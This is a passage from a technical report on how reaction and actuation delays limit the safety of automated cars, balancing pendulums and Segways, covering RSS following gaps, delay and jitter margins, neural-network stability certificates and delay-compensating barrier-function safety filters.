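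Without the extra 0.3 s, the reaction times would be 0.489 and 0.570 s, and the required gaps would be 40.0 and 42.6 m. These reaction times are longer than in the simulations because a real car has to detect objects with its sensors, whereas the simulator supplied the detections directly. For on-board planning, sensing and detection add 5.3 m to the simulated gap, more than the 4.1 m added by moving the simulated planner to a server.

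### The quantile and the worst case

One cycle in 100 takes longer than the 0.99 quantile, so at ten cycles a second the car exceeds its assumed reaction time about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues argue that this quantile is sufficient because the next cycle comes only 0.1 s later and will very probably be fast enough.

However, those 0.1 s add to the reaction time, which can reach 0.419 s if one cycle is too slow and the car reacts in the next. The required gap then grows from 34.7 to 37.8 m. In the rule's worst case, a car that kept only 34.7 m would hit the car in front at about 5 m/s. This possible delay is a reason to use 0.419 s in the formula.

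A slow cycle can cause a crash only when it coincides with hard braking by the front car at a gap close to the minimum. If slow cycles occurred independently of one another, two in a row would happen about every 17 minutes and three in a row about every 28 hours, and few of these would coincide with an emergency.

But slow cycles may not be independent. Dehler and colleagues mention that dense traffic increases latency, so a crowded junction, where gaps are short and sudden braking is common, can slow many cycles in a row. An overloaded computer can do the same. With five slow cycles in a row, the reaction time could reach 0.819 s and the required gap 50.6 m. A car that kept 34.7 m back could then hit the car in front at 11 m/s.

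The 500 runs are not enough to rule this out. Each run timed the reaction to a newly created object, so the results do not show whether slow cycles come in groups. The 0.99 quantile of 500 measurements also depends on only about the five slowest. Even if all 500 reactions had stayed below some limit, the true rate of slower ones could be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or one every 17 seconds.

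A worst-case bound would need limits on each program's computing time and on the number of consecutive slow cycles, in the densest traffic the car will meet. Such limits are hard to give for a radio link, but the car needs them only for its own computer and sensors because the monitor and the fallback run on board.

### Cars that cut in

Even a car that keeps the required gap can lose it when another car moves in front. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is at fault, but a collision may still happen.

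Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* that sensing delay makes such collisions more likely. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The researchers took 334 sets of control parameters fitted to data from commercial systems. A controller is stable if disturbances to the gap die out over time. All 334 sets gave a stable controller without sensing delay, but only 208 did with a delay of 0.3 s.

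Zhang and colleagues then simulated cut-ins with 50 of the stable sets. The car cutting in was up to 5 m closer than the controller's target distance and up to 5 m/s slower than the car behind it. They assumed that the following car brakes as hard as it can once it senses the new one. There were no collisions without delay, but with a delay of 0.3 s the collision probability averaged 10% and reached 80% in the most aggressive cut-in.

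A car with a stable controller can still collide because stability concerns only where the gap settles, and the gap may reach zero first. In one simulated cut-in, the delay reduced the smallest gap from 3.43 m to 0.77 m, although the final gap was the same. The size of the delay matters less in a mild cut-in. When the new car was 3 m too close and 3 m/s slower, the collision probability was only 2%.

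Earlier information can make up for some of the delay. When the following car predicted the cut-in 0.6 s in advance, the average collision probability fell from 10% to 1%. A radio link can also provide an early warning, so it does not always lengthen the reaction time. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) simulates human drivers on a motorway who receive warnings from their car's sensors or by radio from other cars.

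In one model, a driver takes 0.85 s to react to a sensor warning, including 0.1 s for detection. Each car's sensors detect only the car ahead, so when the first of three cars brakes, the third driver reacts after 1.7 s. A radio message from the first car cuts this to at most 0.86 s. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 30 m in the time saved. More than 20% of cars needed radio equipment before radio warnings prevented more collisions than sensors did.

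### Reaction time in standards and regulations

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, sets out what a self-driving car's safety model must assume about other road users. The overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) lists a maximum reaction time for other road users in several scenarios, for example for a driver behind the self-driving car. When the self-driving car is the one following, the only required assumption is a limit on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, which is B in the RSS formula. The assumptions do not cover the self-driving car's own reaction time. The scope statement on IEEE's working-group page also excludes perception and prediction errors, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

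The overview quotes a German regulation that allows a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example at 20 m/s, using this value instead of 8 m/s² adds 5 m to the required gap, more than the simulated server adds.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within its lane. It limits reaction time indirectly by requiring the system to avoid certain collisions with cars that cut in, which a system that reacts too slowly will fail to do. According to the text on the legal database Lexploria, this rule applies if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before a defined point in the manoeuvre. In situations without a specific rule, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Traffic rules governed the values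 for the time gaps when following another car, according to a Korean expert's remark in a UN working-party report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

For fully automated vehicles in the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) classes braking for an emerging hazard as a function that works over "milliseconds". When applying for approval, the manufacturer must describe any functions outside the vehicle, such as those on a backend server, and this would include a remote planner.

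The UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could use its safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, to justify the reaction time it assumes. One of the drafts, a regulation for approving vehicles, counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

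## How much delay a balancing controller can bear

A drone can compensate for a slow computer by flying more slowly, and a car by keeping further back, but a balancing machine has no such option because gravity sets how fast it falls. Corrections that come too late add to its sway instead of damping it. Beyond a certain delay, any disturbance, however small, makes it fall over.

The inverted pendulum from the first section, a 2 kg mass on top of a 1 m rod with a motor at the pivot, is the simplest such machine. For a small lean θ, in radians, its motion follows

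θ″ = p²θ + u/(ml²),

where u is the motor's torque, m the mass, l the length of the rod and p = √(g/l) = 3.13 per second. With the motor off, a lean grows in proportion to e^(pt) and doubles about every 0.22 s. Control engineers call the pendulum the plant and p its unstable pole.

A simple controller measures the lean and its rate of change and sets the torque to

u = −ml²(kθ + dθ′).

The first term pushes the pendulum toward upright like a spring, and the second resists motion. Without delay, k = 54.9 and d = 9.51 bring the pendulum back quickly with little overshoot.

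### The feedback loop and its frequency response

The lean determines the torque and the torque changes the lean, so every disturbance travels round a loop. To find out whether it grows, engineers cut the loop on paper and follow a sine wave once around it. In a linear system the wave keeps its frequency, but its amplitude changes by a factor, called the gain, and it lags by part of a cycle, called the phase lag. The frequency response L(jω) combines the two in one complex number for each frequency ω. For the pendulum and its controller,

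L(jω) = −(k + jωd)/(ω² + p²).

By convention, L leaves out the minus sign in the control rule, which inverts the wave. If L(jω) = −1 at some frequency, L inverts the wave too, so the two inversions cancel and the wave returns unchanged after each trip around the loop. The pendulum then sways at that frequency forever, on the border between stability and instability.

The gain of this loop falls as the frequency rises, reaching 1 at the crossover frequency of 10 rad/s, or about 1.6 sways a second. There the wave lags by 120°. Another 60° of lag would bring L to −1, so the phase margin is 60°.

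A delay of τ multiplies L by e^(−jωτ), which leaves the wave's amplitude unchanged and adds a lag of ωτ radians. The pendulum reaches the border of stability when this lag equals the phase margin at the crossover frequency. The delay margin is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency, as Mirkin derives in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*. Here, it is (π/3)/10 ≈ 0.105 s.

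A faster loop tolerates less delay. With the same phase margin but a crossover frequency of 20 rad/s, the pendulum could tolerate only 52 ms of delay. Mirkin compares two loops with a phase margin of 135°. The slower one tolerates a delay of 23.6 s, while the other, which responds 100 times faster, tolerates 0.24 s.

When a loop's gain crosses 1 at several frequencies, *Adaptive Control* (2024) takes the smallest ratio of phase margin to frequency as the delay margin, and recommends a margin of at least one sampling period. One such loop, an example from Mirkin, is stable without delay, unstable at a delay of 1 time unit, stable again at 5 and unstable at 11. A successful test on a slow computer therefore does not prove that the same controller will work on a faster one, where the delay is shorter.

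### Delay as a bounded model error

Robust control can treat a delay as an error in the model. If e^(−jωτ) = 1 + Δ, then Δ is the difference that the delay makes to a sine wave, and its size is

|Δ| = 2|sin(ωτ/2)| ≤ min(ωτ, 2).

The error is small for slow waves but can reach 2 for fast ones, because a delay of half a cycle turns the wave upside down.

The small-gain theorem shows how much error a feedback loop can tolerate. Suppose two stable systems feed into each other, and define each system's gain as the most it can amplify a signal. If the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable because every disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

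To apply this to the pendulum, let T = L/(1 + L), the frequency response of the closed loop without delay. With delay, the expression that must never become zero is

1 + L(1 + Δ) = (1 + L)(1 + TΔ).

The first factor causes no trouble, because the loop is stable without delay. The second cannot become zero if |TΔ| < 1, so the pendulum is certain to be stable if

|T(jω)| · min(ωτ, 2) < 1 at every frequency.

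*Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) uses this test with the exact size of Δ.

For the pendulum, ω|T(jω)| peaks at 10.06, at a frequency of 11.7 rad/s, so the test guarantees stability for delays up to 1/10.06 s, or 99 ms. The true limit is 105 ms, and using the exact formula for |Δ| gives a limit very close to that.

Unlike the phase margin, this test can cover other errors at the same time as delay. If the motor's torque may also be off by up to 10%, the total error is at most 0.1 + 1.1ωτ. Replacing min(ωτ, 2) with this bound lowers the guaranteed delay from 99 to 82 ms.

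### Delay that varies from cycle to cycle

A real computer rarely takes the same time at every step, and testing a controller only at the shortest and longest times does not show that it is stable when the time varies between them. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (Schwarzmann and Lunze, 2026) describes a controller that is stable when every sampling interval is 15% too long and when every interval is 15% too short, but unstable when long and short intervals alternate. This can happen because the state is multiplied by a different matrix for each interval length. Applying either matrix repeatedly shrinks the state, but alternating the two can make it grow.

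They use a version of the small-gain theorem that holds for errors that change over time. They compute the largest change that an interval of any permitted length can make to one step of the model, then multiply it by the gain of the rest of the loop. If the product is below 1, the loop is stable for every sequence of permitted intervals.

Variation in the delay itself allows a similar argument. Suppose the delay can take any value up to τ_max and can jump at any time. The delayed command then differs from the current one by no more than the command can have changed during the last τ_max seconds. For a sine wave, the rate of change is ω times the amplitude, and the theorem gives

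|T(jω)| < 1/(τ_max · ω) at every frequency.

Kao and Lincoln (2004) established this criterion and a version for digital controllers in *Simple Stability Criteria for Systems with Time-Varying Delays*. *Use of upper bound delay estimate in stability analysis and robust control* applies it to control over a network, using an estimated upper bound on the delay as τ_max.

The criterion contains the same bound, ωτ, that gave 99 ms for the pendulum, so that figure holds for any pattern of delays. Compared with a constant delay, a varying one lowers the delay this loop can tolerate by at most 6 ms.

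The criterion also covers how long the computer holds each command. This controller uses only the latest measurement, so holding a command for up to P has the same effect as a delay that varies between L and P + L. The pendulum is stable if the reaction time ρ = P + L stays below 99 ms. A platform with P = 50 ms and L = 40 ms meets this condition. With L = 150 ms, as on the robot in the first section, the controller fails because even a constant delay of that length makes the pendulum fall.

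Digital controllers allow a sharper test. If the delay is shorter than one sampling period, the command in force is always either the newest or the one before it. The error the delay causes in the command is therefore either zero or the difference between two successive commands, which is small when the commands change slowly. Lincoln uses this fact to derive the test in *A Simple Stability Criterion for Control Systems with Varying Delays*, for plants that are stable without control.

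Lincoln's example is the loop that keeps a DVD player's laser in focus, which samples 50,000 times a second. With a high-gain controller, the test could not guarantee stability even for delays within one sampling period, and with some noise the focus error could grow without bound at delays close to one period. With lower gain, the test guaranteed stability for delays of up to two periods, or 40 microseconds. At slightly longer delays, the error could grow without bound, so the test's limit was close to the true one in this example.

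Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004), in *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control*, used the digital version of the criterion to set limits for software. Suppose the latency varies between a minimum L₀ and L₀ + J. The jitter margin is the largest J for which the loop is guaranteed to stay stable, however the latency varies within that range. It depends on L₀ and falls to zero when L₀ reaches the delay margin.

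They computed it for two controllers of the same plant, both with a sampling period of 10 ms:

| Controller | Delay margin | Largest jitter margin | Shortest latency at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, a standard industrial type | 7.8 ms | 3.7 ms | 0 ms |
| LQG, an optimal type, designed for a 5 ms delay | 15.5 ms | 7.1 ms | 4.8 ms |

The PID controller tolerates a constant delay of 7.8 ms, but the criterion guarantees stability under a freely varying delay only up to 3.7 ms. The drop was much smaller for the pendulum, so a designer cannot infer the jitter margin from the delay margin. The LQG controller tolerates the most jitter when the shortest latency is close to the delay it was designed for.

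The jitter margin sets a deadline for the computer, which must have each command ready within L₀ plus the jitter margin. Cervin and colleagues also show how to choose a deadline that preserves some phase margin. For the LQG controller, whose shortest latency is 5 ms, keeping the equivalent of a 20° phase margin requires a deadline of 6.4 ms after each sample. The guarantee holds only if the computer meets every deadline, which the model race car in a later section fails to do.

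### A limit that no fixed linear controller can pass

A different controller could tolerate more than 105 ms, but only up to a limit. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) shows that a linear time-invariant controller, whose rule is linear and stays the same over time, cannot have a delay margin above 2/p if the plant has a real unstable pole p.

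For the 1 m pendulum, 2/p is 0.64 s. In that time, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A shorter pendulum falls faster, so the limit for a 25 cm rod would be 0.32 s.

Middleton and Miller also prove that a controller can tolerate delays as close to the limit as desired if the plant has no other unstable pole and no unstable zero. An unstable zero makes a plant respond to certain commands in the wrong direction at first. If the pendulum had one at z = 10 per second, the limit would fall to 2/p − 2/z, or 0.44 s.

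A controller close to the delay limit is too fragile to use. In Middleton and Miller's construction, the loop gain is barely above 1 at low frequencies, so a slightly weaker motor is enough to destabilize the system. They describe the controller as a way to find the limit and advise against using it in practice.

For a controller without memory that follows the rule kθ + dθ′, the delay margin can approach at most √2/p, or 0.45 s, and only when the spring term kθ barely outweighs gravity. Margins between 0.45 s and 0.64 s are possible only for controllers that also use past measurements or commands.

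The 2/p limit applies to a single controller that must work at every delay from zero up to the margin. If the delay is constant and known, a controller can use its past commands to predict the present lean and so balance the pendulum at longer delays. That controller may fail if the actual delay is shorter. The limit does not apply to controllers whose rule changes over time. Miller and Davison (2002), in *Use of time-varying control to achieve an arbitrarily large delay margin*, show that linear controllers of this kind can reach any delay margin.

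The theorem does not directly cover neural networks, which are nonlinear, but a smooth network with fixed weights behaves like a linear controller when the lean is very small. So no single network of this kind can reliably damp small sways at every delay from zero up to a limit longer than 0.64 s.

### Moving a controller to another plant

A new machine can differ from the old one in more than its delay. Its motor may be stronger, for example, or its mass may sit lower. The ν-gap, or Vinnicombe metric, measures the distance between two plants by how differently they behave under feedback. For plants G₁ and G₂ with one input and one output, Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, define it as the largest value over all frequencies of

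|G₁ − G₂| / √((1 + |G₁|²)(1 + |G₂|²)).

The result lies between 0 and 1. The formula applies only if certain curves wind around a critical point the same number of times. If the counts differ, the distance is 1 even when the formula gives a small number, because any gradual change from one plant to the other would pass through a plant at distance 1.

The denominator shrinks differences that feedback can correct. Two plants with gains of 100 and 200 at some frequency are 0.005 apart at that frequency, because strong feedback makes both follow the controller closely. Plants with gains of 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart.

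The guarantee compares this distance with a stability margin b, also between 0 and 1. It is the inverse of the largest factor by which the loop can magnify disturbances at the plant's input and output. If a controller has a margin b on the first plant and the distance to the second is less than b, it also stabilises the second. The rule cannot be relaxed for controllers in general, because at any larger distance some controller with that margin fails. According to MathWorks, the margin b₂ that remains on the second plant satisfies

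arcsin b₂ ≥ arcsin b₁ − arcsin δ,

where b₁ is the margin on the first plant and δ is the distance between them.

These numbers depend on the units. With the lean in radians, its rate in units of 10 rad/s and the torque in units of 220 N·m, the pendulum's controller has a margin of 0.28, calculated with the version of the formula for plants with two measured outputs. Shortening the rod from 1 m to 0.8 m gives a plant at a distance of about 0.21 from the original. The controller is therefore guaranteed to balance the shorter pendulum too, with a margin of at least 0.06.

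For delay, the ν-gap test is much more conservative than the small-gain test. An extra delay of about 28 ms produces a distance of 0.28, which equals the whole margin, although the loop can tolerate 105 ms. The ν-gap test is more conservative because its guarantee has to hold for every plant at that distance, including ones that are much harder to control than a delayed pendulum.

Engineers often don't know the second plant well enough to use the formula, so Guerrero and colleagues estimate the distance from experiments. They send the same signal through the real plant and the model, find the frequencies where the weighted difference is largest, and concentrate the next signal there. In simulations of gas turbines, their estimates closely matched the exact values. The method assumes that the plant is linear and stable, so a pendulum would have to be tested while a controller was balancing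 it.

### From stability to a set of starting states

Within the delay margin, small sways die out, but the margin doesn't show how far the pendulum can lean and still recover. Similarly, a car with a stable cruise controller can still hit another car that cuts in.

For the pendulum, the limit comes from the motor, which cannot overcome gravity beyond a lean of 0.153 rad. Suppose a gust leaves the pendulum at rest at some lean, with the motor idle until the controller reacts. During the reaction time ρ the tendency to fall grows by e^(pρ), so even the best controller can recover only from leans below

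0.153 · e^(−pρ).

| Reaction time | Largest recoverable lean, motor idle | Largest recoverable lean, motor pushing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.153 rad | 0.153 rad |
| 50 ms | 0.131 rad | 0.109 rad |
| 200 ms | 0.082 rad | 0.011 rad |

The last column assumes that the motor is pushing at full torque in the direction of the fall, which a worst-case bound has to allow for. Under this assumption, almost none of the safe set is left at 200 ms.

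The motor also limits how much delay a time-varying controller can tolerate. In theory, such a controller could tolerate 2 s, but a lean grows about 500-fold in that time. If the motor were idle during the delay, the pendulum would have to start within 0.0003 rad of upright for the motor to recover it.

### A certified set for a neural network

The values in the table assume the best possible controller, and a trained network may recover from far fewer states. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) shows how to compute a set of starting states from which a given network is certain to return the plant to equilibrium.

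Their method treats the network as a linear controller with a bounded error, much as the small-gain test treats a delay. Each neuron in the network adds up its inputs and passes the sum ν through an activation function. In their examples this is tanh, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero. For positive ν, the curve always lies between 0 and ν. If ν stays between −0.6 and 0.6, it lies between 0.895ν and ν, which is a much tighter bound. In general, if α and β are the slopes of the two lines, the activation φ(ν) satisfies

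(φ(ν) − αν)(βν − φ(ν)) ≥ 0.

This inequality is a quadratic constraint. The analysis covers every output that the inequality allows each neuron, so whatever it proves also holds for the real network.

To prove that the state converges, Yin and colleagues look for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the state measured from equilibrium and P is a matrix. V plays the part of an energy, and if it falls at every step, the state approaches equilibrium. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. The calculation has three steps:

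1. Choose a range for the inputs to the first layer of neurons, and work out the resulting ranges and slopes for all later layers.
2. Look for a matrix P for which V falls at every step, whatever outputs the constraints allow, and for which the first layer's inputs stay in the chosen range throughout the ellipsoid.
3. Among all such matrices, choose one that gives a large ellipsoid.

Steps 2 and 3 form a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve. A state that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it and converges. If the ellipsoid also lies within the constraint set, it is an inner approximation of the safe set.

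Widening the range in step 1 leaves room for a larger ellipsoid, but it also loosens the bounds on each neuron, possibly too much to prove anything. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a series of ranges and keeping the best.

Integral quadratic constraints describe the model mismatch. They are similar inequalities, summed over time, that relate the inputs and outputs of the unknown part of the plant. V must then fall overall for every mismatch that satisfies them.

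#### The pendulum and the vehicle

The first example is a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a 0.5 m rod and a motor limited to 0.7 N·m. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a network with two layers of 32 neurons to balance it with 50 commands a second. They modeled the difference between gravity's true pull and its linear approximation as a bounded error, and treated the motor's limit the same way. The method found an ellipsoid of starting states from which the pendulum settles upright, all with leans below 0.73 rad.

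The pendulum in this example is easier to balance than its short rod suggests, because strong friction lowers its unstable pole p from 4.4 to about 1.3 per second. The 2/p limit on its delay margin would be about 1.5 s.

In the second example, a network of the same size steers a car along a straight lane at 28 m/s. The state consists of the car's sideways position, its heading error and the rates of change of both. The actual steering may differ from the command by any linear time-invariant error with a gain of up to 0.1. The method again produced an ellipsoid of states from which the car returns to its path under every such error.

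Yin and colleagues then tightened the description of the neurons by adding constraints that link each neuron's output at one step to its output at the next. This raised the determinant of P⁻¹, which they use as a measure of volume, from 320,000 to 1.1 million. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the new ellipsoid had about 1.9 times the volume of the old one. The widest workable input range for the first layer also rose, from 0.67 to 1.4.

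A better description of the same network almost doubled the size of the set, so the first result had left out many safe states. The second may also leave out many, because the method finds only ellipsoids, though the true region can have any shape, and because the constraints still allow outputs that the neurons never produce.

#### Delay and larger networks

Neither example includes a delay, although the theory allows for one. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) describes constraints for both constant and varying delays, in the form that Yin and colleagues use for model error. A constant delay of a whole number of cycles is simpler to handle, because the commands that have not yet taken effect can be added to the state. At 50 commands a second, a 100 ms delay adds five numbers to the two in the pendulum's state. The certified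 ellipsoid would then depend on both the lean and the pending commands.

The size of the network is a greater obstacle. The matrix inequality has at least one row for each state variable and each neuron, so the car, with four state variables and 64 neurons, needs at least 68 rows. The improved description also adds one state variable per neuron, so P grows from 10 distinct entries to at least 2,346. A network with a million neurons would need at least a million rows, far more than such software can handle. The network's input must also be the state or a linear function of it, which excludes controllers that work from camera images.

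Later work uses the same constraints to design controllers as well as to check them. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) bounds how far a network's activations can change between two inputs and uses these bounds to derive matrix conditions for a controller. The paper acknowledges that using the bounds makes the results more conservative. Schwarzmann and Lunze's method covers varying sampling intervals, but their controllers are linear. So when the network is large, either kind of proof is practical only for a small controller or safety filter around it.

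## Keeping a Segway and an automated truck safe when commands act late

Many safety filters use a barrier function, and the standard proof for these filters assumes that every command takes effect immediately. Simulations of a balancing robot and an automated truck show how these filters fail when commands act late and how they can compensate by predicting the state in which each command will take effect.

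### The barrier condition

Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A filter that waited until h reached zero could intervene too late. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast h may fall at every moment:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α increases with h and is zero at h = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross. With the simplest choice, α(h) = γh, h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

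Suppose a truck must stay at least 3 m behind the vehicle in front, plus the distance it covers in 2 s. If D is the gap and v the truck's speed, then

h = D − 3 − 2v.

The gap changes at the rate w − v, where w is the speed of the vehicle in front, and v changes at the commanded acceleration u. So dh/dt = w − v − 2u, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ (w − v + γh)/2.

When the truck drives at 20 m/s, 48 m behind a vehicle driving at 15 m/s, h = 5 m. With γ = 0.4 per second, the truck must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At the same speeds on the boundary, it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more.

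If a learned controller asks for the command u_c, the filter picks the permitted command closest to it:

minimise |u − u_c|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

In most machine models the command enters the dynamics linearly, so the condition is linear in u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every control cycle. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) also gives an explicit formula for the solution when there is a single condition and no limit on the command. For the truck, the formula selects the lower of u_c and the limit above. If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the truck brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead. The filter changes nothing if the network already commands braking at 2 m/s².

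The proof also requires that the machine can meet the condition everywhere in the set, which is hard to verify when its commands have limits. Suppose the truck is on the boundary at 20 m/s, and the vehicle in front brakes from the same speed at 8 m/s² until it stops. To keep h at zero, the truck's braking must reach 5.7 m/s². If the brakes can't do that, h describes only a constraint set, and the truck needs a different barrier function.

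### A safe set defined by a backup controller

A Segway is a two-wheeled vehicle that balances like an inverted pendulum. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) simulated one that had to stay within 0.5 m of a fixed point. Its safe set depends on its position, speed, lean and rate of lean. A barrier function of position alone would not work, because a Segway must lean back before it can slow down, and to lean back it has to drive its wheels further forward.

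Singletary and colleagues approximate this set using a backup controller that steers the Segway into a small region already known to be safe, rather than computing the set on a grid. A state belongs to the backup set if, starting from it, the backup controller would keep the Segway within 0.5 m for a fixed time and bring it into the small region by the end. Every such state is safe because the backup controller is one way to stay within the limit. The backup set is an inner approximation because a better controller might also keep the Segway safe when starting from other states.

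In each cycle, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state and applies the barrier condition along the simulated path, so it never has to compute the boundary of the backup set. To apply the condition, it calculates how a small change in the current state would shift each later point on the path, and from that how the current command affects h at that point. The Segway's filter imposes the condition at the ten points closest to the limit.

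Model predictive shielding, described in the first section, runs a similar simulation but uses the result as a yes-or-no test. The barrier version can correct the command gradually as the backup path gets closer to the limit.

#### Between two samples

The computer holds each command for a whole sampling period while the Segway keeps moving, so a command that meets the barrier condition when the filter computes it may violate the condition before the period ends. Singletary and colleagues therefore require the command to meet the condition at every state the Segway could reach within one period under any allowed command.

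This condition is stricter than necessary, since the Segway will follow only one path. But that path depends on the command, so checking only that path would make the constraint nonlinear in u, and the problem would no longer be a quadratic program. Very close to the boundary, the condition may have no solution. The filter then applies the backup controller's command, which keeps the Segway safe by the definition of the set.

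The filter now has to simulate the backup controller from a whole set of starting states, and numerical bounds on so many paths are hard to compute reliably. If the system is incrementally stable, the filter needs only one simulation, from the estimated state. Incremental stability means that two copies of the system given the same commands never drift further apart, by a suitable measure of distance, so all the other paths stay at least as close to the simulated one as they were at the start.

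A small difference in a Segway's lean grows over time, so Singletary and colleagues add an inner feedback loop to stop the growth. The loop works only while the motor has enough torque left for it, so they choose the feedback gain that needs the least torque. The filter handles errors in the state estimate in the same calculation, by adding them to the set of states it checks.

#### Using the predicted state

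If each command takes effect n sampling periods after the filter computes it, the filter can work with the state that the Segway will have reached by then:

1. Estimate the present state from the sensors.
2. Simulate the Segway forward through the last n commands, which have not taken effect yet.
3. Apply the barrier condition at the resulting state and choose the new command.
4. Store the new command and drop the oldest one.

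The condition stays linear in u because the n earlier commands are fixed. However, the prediction cannot include a push that the Segway receives after the measurement. If the resulting error has a known bound, the filter can account for it by checking a larger set of states. It can do the same for a delay that is not a whole number of periods.

#### The simulation

The simulated controller had to estimate the Segway's state from noisy sensor data. With the basic filter, which ignores sampling and delay, the Segway stayed within its 0.5 m limit at 40 updates a second. It crossed the limit at 20 updates a second, and also when its commands took effect 30 ms late. The stricter filter kept it within the limit.

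Lengthening the update period by 25 ms made the basic filter fail, although its code and continuous-time proof had not changed. Its success at 40 updates a second is weak evidence that it is safe at that rate, because the proof assumes continuous updates and the simulation covered only one manoeuvre.

### A truck behind a braking vehicle

*Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) simulates an automated truck that responds to commands after 0.5 s. The engine and brakes cause this delay. A slow computer's latency would add to the 0.5 s, and the calculation would be the same. The paper uses the function h from the example above, which requires a fixed time gap and is simpler than the RSS distance rule. When h is negative, the truck is too close but has not necessarily hit anything.

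The truck's controller computes

u = 0.4(V − v) + 0.5(w − v), with V = (D − 5)/2,

where V and the value used for w may not exceed the speed limit of 20 m/s. Without delay, this controller meets the barrier condition with γ = 0.4 and needs no filter. When the truck follows at a steady speed below the limit, h settles at 2 m.

#### Predicting the state

Let τ be the delay from command to effect. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the state at the moment a new command takes effect is

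x(t + τ) = x(t) + ∫₀^τ [f(x(t+s)) + g(x(t+s)) u(t+s−τ)] ds.

The integral contains only commands that the controller has already sent. For the truck, it gives

v(t + τ) = v(t) + ∫ u(s) ds, from t − τ to t,

D(t + τ) = D(t) + ∫ [w(s) − v(s)] ds, from t to t + τ.

The truck can calculate its own future speed from its recent commands. Calculating the future gap also requires information about how the vehicle in front will move during the next 0.5 s. In the first simulation, that vehicle transmits its intended acceleration by radio.

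The controller then uses the predicted values instead of the current ones. In the model, the predicted state follows the same equations as a truck without delay, so the proof for the delay-free controller applies to it. If the sensor data are also old, the prediction must start at the time of the observation and cover the whole latency L.

#### How the uncompensated controller fails

In the simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the vehicle in front braked hard to a stop. The truck broke the distance rule when its controller used the present state, but not when the controller used the predicted state.

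A calculation with their parameters shows why. Suppose both vehicles drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, so h = 2 m, and the vehicle in front begins to brake at 8 m/s². After 0.5 s it has slowed to 16 m/s, the gap is 44 m and h is 1 m. The barrier condition now requires the truck to brake at 1.8 m/s² or more. But the command now taking effect was computed when the braking began, before the gap or either speed had changed, so the truck isn't braking. After about 0.75 s, h becomes negative.

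| Controller | Smallest h |
|---|---|
| Uses the present state | −2.2 m |
| Uses the predicted state, with the braking announced 0.5 s in advance | 2 m |
| Uses the predicted state, assuming that the front vehicle's present acceleration will continue | 1 m |

In the last case, the truck detects a change in the other vehicle's acceleration immediately but can't predict it. It loses 1 m of margin in the first 0.5 s, when no new command can take effect, and then recovers as a truck without delay would. Prediction compensates for the delay when the truck can foresee a change, but the truck still responds 0.5 s late to changes it can't predict.

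### Commands already sent

A filter cannot recall commands that have already been sent, so for the first τ seconds after it starts, the machine carries out those earlier commands. The proofs for the Segway and the truck therefore assume that the state stays in the safe set throughout this interval, not just at its start.

Suppose the truck is closing on the vehicle in front at 5 m/s when its filter starts. If both vehicles hold their speeds, h falls by 2.5 m in the next 0.5 s. If the pending commands instead accelerate the truck at 1 m/s², h falls by 3.6 m, because the truck closes faster and the gap it needs grows with its speed. So the filter can guarantee safety from the start only if h is at least 3.6 m when it takes over.

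*Data-Driven Safe Output Regulation of Strict-Feedback Linear Systems with Input Delay* (2026) treats one case in which safety is guaranteed only from the end of the first delay onward.

The same requirement applies again whenever the filter restarts or takes over from a human driver. While it runs without interruption, it has approved all pending commands itself, so the requirement is met as long as its predictions are right.

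### When the prediction is wrong

A prediction can be wrong because the model is inaccurate, because the delay differs from its assumed value or because something else moves unexpectedly. The 2021 paper by Molnar and colleagues simulates the third case with an automated car that responds after 1 s. The car's controller assumes that the car in front will keep its speed. The automated car stayed in the safe set until the car in front slowed down.

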